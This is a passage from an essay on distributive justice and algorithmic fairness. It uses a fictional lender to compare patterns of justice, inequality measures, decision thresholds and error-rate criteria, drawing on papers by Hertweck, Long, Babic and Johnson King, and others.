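Fadina and Schmidt treat the initial savings inconsistently, subtracting them from the buyer's wealth but including them in the renter's. If they subtracted the savings in both cases, the renter would have 100,000, and a buyer who defaulted would be 60,000 better off than a renter. The mortgage would then benefit every applicant, so there would be no break-even probability, calculated earlier as 0.2. But the figures probably understate the harm of default, because they leave out mortgage interest and assume that even a defaulter has earned roughly enough to repay the loan. It therefore remains unclear in this example whether default is worse than renting. The 6,000 doesn't depend on the answer, because the value of a rejection cancels out when the acceptance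 rates are equal.

A more detailed model in the same paper treats the borrower's wealth after ten years as random, following a bell curve with an average 20,000 above the debt and a standard deviation of 30,000. This implies a 25% chance of default. The paper reports 256,000 for repayment and 54,000 for default, and describes the loss as possibly severe when the borrower can't repay. But both figures are multiplied by the probability of the outcome. Dividing by those probabilities gives an average of about 343,000 for borrowers who repay and 212,000 for those who default. The paper's formula gives rejected applicants an average of 210,000, so even in this model, borrowers who default do no worse on average than those who are rejected.

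For mortgages, they finally recommend adjusting acceptance rates and also reducing the harm of default. They assume that the bank can't change repayment rates, whereas the college can change completion rates. If a defaulter ended up with 235,000 instead of 160,000, the gap at equal acceptance rates would fall from 6,000 to 3,000. Closing the gap completely this way would require default to be as good for the borrower as repayment.

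## Which utility gaps are unjust?

On average, members of group 2 gain 2.88 less from the fictional lender than members of group 1. Whether this gap is unjust depends on two moral judgements. The first is about who has an equal claim to benefit. Applicants who would repay do equally well in both groups, so there is no gap if only they are compared. The second is about how benefits should be distributed. Some people accept a gap if the worse-off group couldn't be made better off.

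### Who has an equal claim?

Hertweck and colleagues use the term *claim differentiator* for a feature that gives people different moral claims to utility. A fair comparison between groups then includes only people who share the feature. If the feature is J and one of its values is j, the two numbers to compare are

E(U | J = j, group 1) and E(U | J = j, group 2),

where E(U | …) is the expected utility of the people described after the bar. If everyone has the same claim, the numbers are 6.08 and 3.20. If only people in the good state have a claim, both numbers are 8 and there is no gap.

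In Hertweck and colleagues' lending example, imaginary representatives of the applicants agree that only people who will repay have a claim to benefit. The obvious defence is that borrowers who repay deserve to benefit because they keep their promise, but people also default because they fall ill or lose their jobs. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are just only when they result from people's choices, would count reckless borrowing against an applicant but not a layoff. Their claim differentiator would be something like how carefully a person handles money, which a bank's records show only indirectly.

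Basing claims on need or merit gives other answers. A patient's need for a drug depends on how ill she is, which may have little to do with whether she will suffer side effects. For college admission, the ability to finish a degree is close to what most people mean by merit, so the good state is easier to defend as a claim differentiator. Hertweck and colleagues think the right claim differentiator depends on the context. Predictive parity seems the hardest rule to defend in these terms because it compares only accepted applicants, so the lender's own decision would determine who has a claim against it.

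Leaving defaulters out of the comparison can also hurt them. The representatives in the lending example want to make good applicants in the worse-off group as well off as possible. In the running example, good applicants average 8 and could average 10 only if the lender accepted all of them. Since it can't tell them apart from the others, it would have to accept everybody. Group 2's overall average would then fall to 1.00, because 50 of its members would default, but the fairness score would still improve. In Hertweck and colleagues' own calculation with German credit data, the fairest rule likewise brings good applicants of both sexes close to the maximum of 10. People who would default could have a claim not to be harmed by a loan even if they have no claim to receive one.

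### Four patterns

Baumann and colleagues take four patterns of justice from political philosophy and state each as a condition on U₁ and U₂, the average utilities of people with equal claims in groups 1 and 2.

Equality requires U₁ = U₂. Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, a question Amartya Sen made famous in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1980). Utility is one possible answer.

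Maximin requires the decision rule that makes the lower of U₁ and U₂ as high as possible. Its main source is *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls, whose "difference principle" allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

Priority to the worse-off requires the decision rule with the highest value of

k × (average of the worse-off group) + (average of the better-off group),

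where k is greater than 1. Derek Parfit set out the idea in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but it doesn't matter in itself whether she is worse off than somebody else.

Sufficiency requires both U₁ and U₂ to reach some minimum, t. Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) with an example that *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) retells. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

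An auditor who knows the two averages can check equality and sufficiency immediately. To check maximin or priority, she also needs to know what averages other decision rules would have produced.

Here are the four patterns applied to the fictional lender, on the assumption that all applicants have an equal claim.

| Pattern | What the lender has to change | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Reject about 32 of the 68 people it accepts in group 1 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
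| Maximin | Nothing | 6.08 | 3.20 |
| Priority | Accept the other 32 people in group 1 | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum of 3 | Nothing | 6.08 | 3.20 |

Group 2's average stays at 3.20 in every row because the lender already accepts everyone in it who can expect to gain from a loan. The lender therefore satisfies maximin. It would still do so if it cut group 1's average to 3.20, because maximin depends only on the lower average. A stricter version, leximin, breaks such ties by choosing the option with the higher average for the better-off group.

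Although priority is known for favouring the worse-off, here it requires the lender to *widen* the gap by making the 32 loans that benefit the applicants but not the lender. These loans help group 1 and take nothing from group 2, so the size of k doesn't matter. Sufficiency depends entirely on the minimum, and if the minimum were 4, no decision rule could satisfy sufficiency.

The patterns differ more when making more loans to one group means making fewer to the other. Suppose the lender has money for only 100 loans. Loans to the best applicants are worth 8.94 each on average in group 1 and 6.40 in group 2.

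| Aim | Loans to group 1 | Loans to group 2 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 68 | 32 | 6.08 | 2.05 |
| Equality | 36 | 50 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Maximin | 50 | 50 | 4.47 | 3.20 |
| Priority, with k = 2 | 50 | 50 | 4.47 | 3.20 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum of 3 | at least 34 | at least 47 | at least 3.04 | at least 3.01 |

Moving a loan from group 1 to group 2 lowers group 1's utility by 8.94 and raises group 2's by 6.40, so the move is better under priority if k is above 1.4. Under equality, 14 loans go unused, because giving them to group 1 would reopen the gap and giving them to group 2 would harm the borrowers.

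### Levelling down

When there is enough money for everyone, equalizing utility lowers group 1's total by 288 units without helping group 2. Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, rejecting the 32 people makes things better in at least one respect. Many philosophers find that impossible to believe, because the rejections make some people worse off and nobody better off.

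Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. They can say that the 32 rejections would remove an injustice but would still be wrong, because the loss of welfare matters more. According to Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin both defend equality in this way, as an account of what justice is before it is compromised with other values. Temkin also argued against the objection's assumption that nothing can be bad in any respect unless it is bad for someone. Many people think it is bad if sinners fare better than saints, even if making the sinners worse off would not benefit any saint. Inequality could be bad in a similar way.

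This reply is more useful to egalitarian philosophers than to a regulator. A rule that demands only equal averages doesn't weigh equality against anything, so an egalitarian who accepts the reply should want a different rule. The reply does help explain why the gap of 2.88 might still be unjust even if the lender can do nothing more for group 2, since the group's complaint may be against whoever caused its lower base rate.

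Baumann and colleagues suggest a compromise in which groups must have equal average utility only if this doesn't leave any group worse off than it would be without the rule. (Their text instead forbids making a group *better* off, apparently by mistake.) In the running example, the compromise places no requirement on the lender. Another proposal, which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call "levelling up", sets a minimum rate for every group, such as an acceptance rate. This doesn't require the lender to turn anyone away, but a minimum acceptance rate above 50% would force it to make harmful loans to group 2, which a minimum average utility would avoid.

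### The people inside the average

Group 2's average utility of 3.20 combines 40 people at 10, 50 at 0 and 10 at −8. Most philosophical theories of justice are about individuals, and the ten defaulters could reasonably object that the group's average doesn't make up for their loss.

Applied to individual results, maximin would require the lender to make no loans. The worst-off people are the 14 borrowers who default, four of them in group 1. The lender can't identify them in advance, so it can be sure of sparing them only by rejecting every applicant. Everyone's utility would then be 0, and the applicants would lose 928 in total.

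The answer changes if maximin applies to people's prospects, meaning the expected utility each applicant has when the lender decides. Rejected applicants have the lowest prospect, 0. The lender can't raise this minimum, because many of them would have a negative prospect with a loan. So the lender's present decisions satisfy maximin for group averages and individual prospects but violate it for individual results.

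### Fair chances and fair results

Economists have argued about prospects and results since the 1950s. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about societies whose preferences, like those of their members, obey the axioms of expected utility. If such a society is indifferent between options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to something indivisible, and it would be equally good for either to have it. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between two equally good results is as good as either result, so society should have no objection to giving the thing to Ann without a toss. Diamond thought society should object, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. He therefore rejected the axiom for society, though he accepted it for individuals.

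The fictional lender could face Diamond's problem with the 32 people in group 1 who have an even chance of repaying. A loan gives each of them an expected utility of 1. If the lender can afford only 16 of these loans, it could choose the recipients alphabetically or by lottery. Either way, the loans add 16 to the group's expected total utility, and about eight borrowers default. Group averages are therefore the same under both methods, even though the lottery gives each applicant an expected utility of 0.5, while alphabetical selection gives half of them 1 and the rest 0.

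But fair chances are not enough for someone who also cares about results. The 50 people the lender accepts in group 2 each have an 80% chance of repaying. If they all work at one factory, which has an 80% chance of staying open, they may all repay or all default. If their jobs are unrelated, about 40 will do well and about ten will be left in debt. Each person's prospects and the group's expected average are the same in both cases, but only the factory workers are certain to end up equal to one another. Whether that is an advantage is debatable, given the 20% risk that all 50 default.

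### Measuring inequality between individuals

Economists have long used inequality indices to compare distributions of income. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply them to decisions. They give each person a benefit of

b = decision − state + 1,

where the decision is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the state is 1 for good and 0 for bad. People who receive what they deserve get 1, accepted people in the bad state get 2, and rejected people in the good state get 0. The measure of unfairness is then

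(1/2n) × the sum of [(b/μ)² − 1] over all n people,

where μ is the average benefit. This is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average. It equals zero only if everyone has the same benefit.

The index is useful because it splits exactly into inequality between groups, which is what would remain if everyone received their own group's average, and inequality within groups. For the fictional lender, the index is 0.111, of which only 0.002 is between groups. Strangely, group 2 is the better-off group, with an average benefit of 1.00 compared with 0.88, because the formula gives the highest benefit to accepted people in the bad state. That is reasonable for defendants whom a court wrongly releases, but not for borrowers who default.

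With the applicants' actual utilities, group 2 is again worse off, but about 94% of the variance is still within the groups. Speicher and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the COMPAS data. As they varied the cut-off of one prediction model, the overall index peaked at nearly 0.6 and the between-group part at 0.01. They also trained models to give white and non-white defendants more equal error rates. As they tightened this constraint, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings overall inequality rose too.

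These figures don't show that gaps between groups are unimportant. Much of the inequality within groups comes from the difference between borrowers who repay and borrowers who default, which no lender can remove without perfect foresight. A gap between groups may also matter more than its share of the variance implies, for instance if it continues a history of discrimination.

The index also can't take negative benefits, which is a problem when outcomes are harmful. Adding a constant to every utility solves this, but the choice of constant is arbitrary and can change the result. If we add 8, equalizing the groups by rejecting 32 people in group 1 would increase overall inequality from 0.109 to 0.121. If we add 20, the same rejections would slightly reduce it.

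### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A world in which everyone has little can score better on an inequality index than one in which nearly everyone has more. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four systems that distribute benefits among five people.

| System | Benefits | Total | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
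| A | 0.8 for everyone | 4 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 5 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 | 0.996 |

Judged by equality alone, A is better than D, although four of the five people are better off under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues instead ask which system a cautious person would choose if she knew she would be one of the five but not which one. Rawls called this position the veil of ignorance. They represent her caution by raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and averaging the results. The last column uses the power 1/2, the square root. She prefers A to B and C to D, because the totals within each pair are equal and she dislikes risk, but she prefers D to A.

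The measure also does not reward levelling down in the running example. With 8 added to each utility to avoid negative numbers, the average square root is 3.37 under the lender's present decisions. It drops to 3.18 if the lender equalizes the groups by rejecting 32 people in group 1.

However, taking square roots of utilities also rules out some loans that are good for people on average. With the same shift as before, an applicant would need a 2/3 chance of repaying for a loan to be worthwhile, although her utilities put the break-even probability at 0.44. If those utilities already include her attitude to risk, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do, taking the square root counts her caution twice. It makes more sense as a way of giving priority to the worse-off. Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance to argue for the highest average utility, with no extra caution. Rawls thought people behind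 the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would choose his principles, including the difference principle.

Heidari and colleagues tested their measure on the COMPAS data by requiring prediction models to reach a minimum level of welfare. Raising the minimum reduced inequality between individuals and differences in error rates between groups, but it also lowered accuracy. They assumed, however, that a favourable decision always helps the person who receives it, and that people in the bad state who receive one benefit most. Under these assumptions, accepting everyone maximizes welfare, yet for the fictional lender it would harm half of group 2.

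### Who bears the departures from justice?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give group comparisons a different purpose. They argue that a theory of distributive justice specifies what each individual should have, and that no real decision system achieves this for everyone. Group fairness rules test whether the departures from this ideal fall more heavily on one group than on another. On this account, rules such as equal opportunity are not themselves theories of just distribution, even though they demand equality.

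Two of their examples show how the questions differ. In one, every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from a small minority. Grades vary so little overall that the grading may look nearly just, and only comparing the groups reveals the bias. In the other, a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin. Many people who deserve loans don't get them, but neither group suffers more than the other.

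The paper recommends choosing a theory of justice, measuring how far individuals are from its ideal, and only then comparing groups in the way that theory requires. For sufficiency, this means comparing the share of people in each group who have enough, because averages can mislead. If 95% of a group are just above the level they need to survive and the rest are far below it, the group's average may be too low. If 95% are just below that level and a few people are very rich, the average may be above it even though nearly everyone has too little to survive. In the running example, both groups' averages exceed a minimum of 3, but 36% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 fall below it.

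For maximin, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group, which here means five people. In group 2, all five are defaulters at −8. In group 1, four are defaulters and one is at 0, so their average is −6.4. The lender could equalize the two averages by accepting only 20 people in group 2, of whom four would default, but this would cut the average for the whole group from 3.20 to 1.28. They acknowledge that an equal spread of departures can still involve levelling down, and they consider setting a minimum for each group instead.

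Their account is persuasive about what group rules can detect, but its verdict on whether a gap is unjust depends heavily on the ideal. Suppose the ideal is to accept everyone who would repay and nobody who would default. By that standard the lender makes 20 mistakes in each group, and the two groups lose almost the same utility from them, 1.92 and 1.80 per person. If the ideal is instead equal utility for all 200 applicants, everyone should have 4.64, but the same decisions leave group 2 with an average of 1.44 less than that and group 1 with 1.44 more.

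### Parity and social welfare

Instead of starting with a fairness rule, one can start with a measure of social welfare and see which rule it supports. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, do this with a family of measures called alpha fairness. Social welfare is the sum over all individuals of

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

or of log(u) when α = 1, where u is the person's expected utility. At α = 0 this is just total utility. Larger values of α give more weight to the worse-off, and the measure approaches maximin as α goes to infinity. Engineers often use α = 1, called proportional fairness, to divide capacity in communication networks.

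In this model, a decision-maker must select a fixed number of people. Everyone starts with some utility, which is lower in the protected group, and being selected raises or lowers it. The decision-maker maximizes welfare by choosing the people whose selection increases it most.

The same can happen at the fictional lender if it can make only 100 loans. Suppose people in group 1 start at 20 and people in group 2 at 10. With α = 0, group 1 has priority because its best applicants gain more from a loan. Once α is above about 0.54, group 2 has priority and each group gets 50 loans, which satisfies statistical parity. Group 2 never gets more than 50, however high α is, because its next applicants would lose from a loan.

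Chen and colleagues find that statistical parity often corresponds to such a modest concern for fairness. In one scenario, protected people gain somewhat less from selection than others, and the decision-maker selects 60% of the population. Parity is then optimal at α = 0.83. Proportional fairness typically calls for selecting a larger share of the protected group than of the rest. The exception is a scenario in which selection harms a third of the protected group. If the decision-maker must select 80% of the population in that scenario, no value of α supports parity, because parity would require selecting people whom selection harms.

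They also find that when the decision-maker selects far fewer people than are qualified, equal opportunity generally requires a smaller α than statistical parity does, so it reflects less concern for the worse-off. They find predictive parity of little use because nearly everyone a selective decision-maker accepts is qualified, which satisfies the rule almost automatically.

For that last finding, Chen and colleagues assume that the decision-maker selects every qualified person in a group before any unqualified one, which rarely happens in lending. The fictional lender accepts ten people in group 2 who default and rejects ten who would have repaid, and it violates predictive parity even though it accepts no more people in that group than would repay. The results on statistical parity don't need this assumption, but they depend on invented utilities and on how much worse off the protected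 group is to begin with.

### Can a lender follow Rawls?

Rawls didn't intend the difference principle for single decisions. He applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions taken together, and warned that they might not suit private associations. Hertweck and colleagues treat a decision algorithm as playing a role like that of a social institution, and this objection challenges that comparison.

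The worst-off group at a lender may not be badly off in life. A third group of applicants might be wealthy retirees who have little use for credit and gain an average of only 1 from the lender. They would be the worst-off group in the lender's utility table, and if loans were scarce, maximin would favour them over group 2 wherever extra loans could raise their average. Rawls's least advantaged are people with poor prospects over their whole lives, and a table that records only what a loan adds doesn't show who they are.

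A lender can still adopt maximin without relying on Rawls's authority. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi describe the difference principle as maximin applied in a particular context under particular conditions, which leaves room for other applications. They also point out that Rawls explained the principle by comparing the expectations of social classes, so group averages have a place in his theory. The analogy with an institution is stronger for a public student-loan agency, or for a credit score that nearly every bank uses, than for one lender among many. But a decision-maker of that size would have to consider people's total prospects.

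It would also have to consider fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls ranked above the difference principle. This principle requires that people with the same talents and motivation have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. If group 2's members repay less often because they had worse schools or less family money, the gap can be unjust by Rawls's standards even though 3.20 is the best this lender can do for them.

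## Does unfairness lie in the outcome or in the decision-maker's concern?

Two lenders could make the same loans even though one holds everyone to the same standard and the other holds group 2 to a higher standard that happens to exclude nobody this year. Their applicants get the same utilities, so anyone who judges fairness only by how utility is divided must call both lenders equally fair. A rival approach is to look for unfairness in the lender's own utility table, particularly in how heavily the lender weighs mistakes about each group.

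### A taste for discrimination

The economist Gary Becker included prejudice in the decision-maker's utilities in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). He assumed that some employers dislike hiring members of a certain group and act as if these workers cost extra. An employer who pays $20 an hour and has a distaste of 10% treats them as if they cost $22, and hires them only if they produce more than others or accept lower wages.

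Suppose the fictional lender dislikes lending to group 2, and each loan there bothers it as much as losing 1 unit of profit. A repaid loan is then worth 1 to the lender instead of 2, and a default −4 instead of −3. Its threshold for group 2 rises from 0.6 to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A distaste of d raises the threshold to (3 + d)/5, so a lender with a distaste above 2 would refuse even a group 2 applicant who was certain to repay.

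This prejudice costs the lender money. If its distaste were slightly above 1, it would refuse all 50 people it now accepts in group 2. They would lose 320 in total, and the lender would lose 50 in profit. A rival without the distaste could make those loans and keep the profit. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, saw this as a weakness in Becker's theory, because competition should drive out prejudiced employers, yet discrimination had lasted for generations.

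### Discrimination without the taste

Edmund Phelps, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), described an employer who has no such distaste and only wants good workers. Each applicant takes a test that measures ability imperfectly. The employer's best estimate of her ability is

reliability × her score + (1 − reliability) × her group's average score,

where reliability runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. With a reliability of 0.5, two applicants who both score 80 get estimates of 75 and 70 if their groups average 70 and 60. Even groups with equal averages can fare differently. If both average 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, a score of 80 leads to estimates of 76 and 70.

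Arrow added in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect few members of a group to have the required skills, those members have less reason to pay for training, so fewer of them acquire the skills. Economists call decisions of this kind statistical discrimination. Hinsch notes in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that it need not involve objectionable attitudes or false beliefs.

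The fictional lender would discriminate statistically if it used group membership to predict repayment. If everything in an applicant's file is equally common among people who repay and people who default, the lender has only her group's base rate to go on. It gives her a success probability of 0.8 if she belongs to group 1 and 0.5 if she belongs to group 2, so with a threshold of 0.6 it lends to her only if she belongs to group 1. To get a loan, a member of group 2 needs facts in her file that are at least 1.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who default, while a ratio of 0.375 is enough for a member of group 1. Group 2 therefore has to supply evidence four times as strong, even though the lender's utilities are the same for both groups.

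### From concern to thresholds

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, build a theory of fairness on Becker's idea. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They represent this concern in the decision-maker's utility function. The decision-maker's preferences, including how bad it considers each kind of error, determine its thresholds, so unequal concern appears as unequal thresholds.

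Their title refers to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that people demand goodwill from one another and resent its absence. If someone steps on your hand, it may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. An applicant might similarly accept a refusal from a lender that weighed her case as it would anyone's, but resent the same refusal from a lender that cared less about people like her.

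The threshold formula can be run backwards to find the weights behind a decision. If t is the threshold, then

loss from a default / gain from a repaid loan = t / (1 − t).

Suppose a lender sets a threshold of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. These thresholds imply ratios of 1.5 and 4, so if a repaid loan is worth 2 to the lender in both groups, the lender weighs a default at 3 in group 1 and at 8 in group 2. Two applicants who each have a 0.7 chance of repaying would each gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 from a loan on average, but only the applicant from group 1 gets one.

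The threshold fixes only the ratio, however, so several attitudes are consistent with 0.8.

| Possible attitude to group 2 | Gain from a repaid loan | Loss from a default |
|---|---|---|
| Its defaults count for more | 2 | 8 |
| Its good applicants count for less | 0.75 | 3 |
| Every loan to it is unpleasant | 1 | 4 |

This may not matter much for Babic and Johnson King's purposes, since all three attitudes disadvantage group 2. It matters more to someone trying to change the lender's behaviour, because a manager who exaggerates the damage from defaults may respond to better accounts, while one who dislikes the applicants probably won't.

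Greater concern for applicants lowers the fictional lender's threshold. A simple way to represent concern is to add a share of the applicant's utility to the lender's own. With a share of one half, the lender's gain from a repaid loan becomes 2 + 5 = 7 and its loss from a default becomes 3 + 4 = 7, so its threshold falls to 0.5. The threshold stays above 0.44, the applicant's break-even probability, however large the share. With no concern, the threshold is 0.6, so indifference to group 2 can't explain a threshold of 0.8. The lender must either be hostile to the group or face some extra cost when lending to it.

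Now suppose the lender has slightly more than this degree of concern for group 1 and none for group 2. It will make the 32 loans in group 1 that it used to refuse, and nothing will change for group 2. These are exactly the loans it should add if the worse-off have priority, but on Babic and Johnson King's view the lender has become less fair. An advantage of their view is that it explains why members of group 2 might object even though they lose nothing. The lender would have refused any of them who had the same chance of repaying as these new borrowers.

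The decision-maker's concern might also affect the probabilities they assign. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) discuss a newspaper reader who learns that only 30% of the women in a survey of university employees were faculty members, and then meets Mary, who is about to start work at a university. They argue that rationality doesn't require the reader to put the chance that Mary is on the faculty at 30%, because the right estimate also depends on the reader's opinion before seeing the survey, which may reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be.

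A lender could treat two groups differently in this way while applying one threshold. Suppose it has seen 18 applicants of a certain type, of whom six repaid. If it started as though it had already seen one repayment and one default, it estimates the chance of repayment at 7/20, or 0.35. If it started as though it had seen 20 repayments and five defaults, its estimate is 26/43, or just over 0.60, and it lends. The difference shrinks as data accumulate. After 1,800 such applicants, of whom 600 repaid, even the more favorable starting opinion gives an estimate of only 0.34. A large bank can therefore express much less concern through its estimates than a newspaper reader can.

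### When thresholds mislead

A lender can set different thresholds for two groups without caring less about either, because mistakes may do more harm in one of them. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) regards a decision procedure as fair if it gives proper weight to the interests of the people it exposes to the risk of error. Greater harm from errors in one group may justify or even require a different threshold. He suggests that detention before trial may be worse for black defendants and their communities, in which case a court should perhaps require a higher risk of reoffending before it detains those defendants.

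Deciding which losses should count is harder. Long asks whether a court could be readier to detain irritating people because fewer others would miss them. Becker described a commercial version, in which the customers are prejudiced. If the fictional lender loses 1 unit of business from prejudiced customers whenever it lends to someone in group 2, its threshold for the group is 0.8 even if it has no prejudice itself. The higher threshold would make financial sense, but most people would still find it unfair. A theory of concern has to explain why the lender may not make group 2 bear the effects of other people's prejudice. One possible answer is that a lender with enough concern for group 2 would accept the lost business.

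Equal thresholds can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose group 2 applicants to whom the lender's model gives a success probability of 0.6 in fact repay 80% of the time. The lender applies a cut-off of 0.6 to everyone but in effect demands 0.8 from group 2. Long counts this as unfair treatment, since the lender could have made the same decisions by using accurate probabilities and openly setting two thresholds. Babic and Johnson King's account of fairness seems to excuse such a mistake if it is honest, though a lender that never checks its model on group 2 probably doesn't care enough about the group.

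Calibrated probabilities don't solve the problem either. The lender could ignore what it knows about individuals in group 2 and give everyone the group's base rate, 0.5. This number is perfectly calibrated, because half of the group would repay. But it is below 0.6, so the lender would refuse all 100 people and the group's average utility would fall from 3.20 to 0. American banks did something similar through redlining, when they refused mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, many of them black. Long accepts that people can object to a calibrated procedure if it is less accurate than it needs to be, or if someone chose it to make them worse off.

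Finally, a decision-maker may have equal concern for everyone but very little of it. The fictional lender's table contains only profits and losses, so the lender is equally indifferent to everybody. A lender that charged both groups such high interest that most borrowers ended up worse off would also pass the test of equal concern. Babic and Johnson King's theory is about fairness between groups, so applicants need some other ground for objecting to a lender that exploits them all alike.

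### Why averages don't reveal the threshold

An outsider rarely sees the lender's utilities or success probabilities. They may see only how many people it accepted from each group and how many of them repaid. For the fictional lender, these two figures support opposite conclusions.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 50% | Against group 2 |
| Repaid, among those accepted | 94% | 80% | In favour of group 2 |
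| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

The repayment figures seem to show favouritism because a lender that held one group to a higher standard would accept only that group's safest applicants, who should repay more often. Becker recommended this comparison, now called the outcome test, to detect discrimination. But the threshold determines the repayment probability of only the *marginal* applicant, whom the lender barely accepts. The average repayment rate also depends on everyone above the threshold, and the accepted applicants in group 1 are far above it. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

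The problem is severe in the running example, because the lender could set the threshold for group 2 anywhere from just above 1/3 to 0.8 and still accept the same 50 people. If a repaid loan is worth 2, these thresholds correspond to a default in that group costing the lender anywhere from just over 1 to 8. Even if the lender's actual thresholds were 0.8 for group 2 and 0.6 for group 1, the outcome test would still suggest that it favoured group 2.

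Real populations have fewer large jumps between one applicant and the next, which makes thresholds easier to estimate. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They estimated officers' search thresholds together with the spread of risk in each group, instead of comparing how often searches of each group found something illegal. They found that this simpler comparison could give misleading results in practice as well as in theory. Their method doesn't observe thresholds directly either, since it relies on assumptions about how risk is distributed.

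### Long's case against equal error rates

Long argues mainly against ProPublica's complaint about the COMPAS program. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested, the program had flagged 805 as high risk, or 44.9%. Of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested, it had flagged 349, or 23.5%. These percentages are false positive rates. A lender's false positives are the good applicants it rejects, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

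Long argues that a difference in these rates is not in itself unfair, and uses a grading example to explain why. Two discussion sections of a course have 30 students each. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, a fifth of the papers that get a B deserved an A but were misgraded by the teacher.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
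|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| All papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if belonging to another group wouldn't have helped Filbert, he can complain only about the mistake, not that the procedure was unfair to his group. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly and given 12 Bs, three of them wrongly, Filbert should even prefer section 2, although its false positive rate would still be higher (40% compared with 15%).

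His other argument is that when base rates differ and the scores are calibrated, a decision-maker generally has to use different thresholds to equalize false positive rates, whatever the interests of the people affected. In Filbert's course, the teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1. If an agency used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid.

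Long thinks the demand for equal rates appeals to people because they confuse it with a fair lottery. If an organizer knew exactly who deserved a place on a trip but had too few places, each deserving person should have the same chance of getting one. A lender doesn't know who will repay, so it can't hold a lottery only among the good applicants.

This is a strong case against treating equal rates as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't answer every complaint behind that requirement. A student who deserves an A but hasn't yet handed in her paper might well prefer section 1, where good papers are less likely to look like B papers. She would be objecting to whatever makes good work in section 2 hard to recognize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for a similar problem, in which people in poor neighbourhoods who would repay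 a loan often lack the features that would let them prove it. And if the teacher used the section's average to help grade each paper, as Phelps's employer would, Filbert might have got his A in section 1. Long treats which features a decision-maker may use as a separate question.

Lippert-Rasmussen disputes Long's claim that fairness requires calibration when thresholds are set properly. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he argues that in ordinary cases such as hiring, people don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

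### Error ratios as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives gives reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't constitute it. She thinks this ratio is a better clue to unfair treatment than calibration and similar measures, which concern what to believe about a person, because fairness usually concerns how to treat them. A court that would rather free ten guilty people than jail one innocent person should show the same priorities for every race. If it makes many more mistakes of one kind in one group, somebody should find out why. The data may be biased, or the court may be adding to an earlier injustice.

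The fictional lender shows why Hellman is right to stop there. In group 1, it rejects 16 good applicants and accepts four who default, a ratio of 4. In group 2, it makes ten mistakes of each kind, a ratio of 1. This makes the lender seem more afraid of defaults in group 1, although it uses the same threshold and utilities for both groups. The ratios differ because the groups contain different mixtures of people. Dividing error rates instead of error counts gives both groups the same ratio, since the lender satisfies equalized odds. Hellman describes the ratio both ways, and the two versions can lead to different suspicions.

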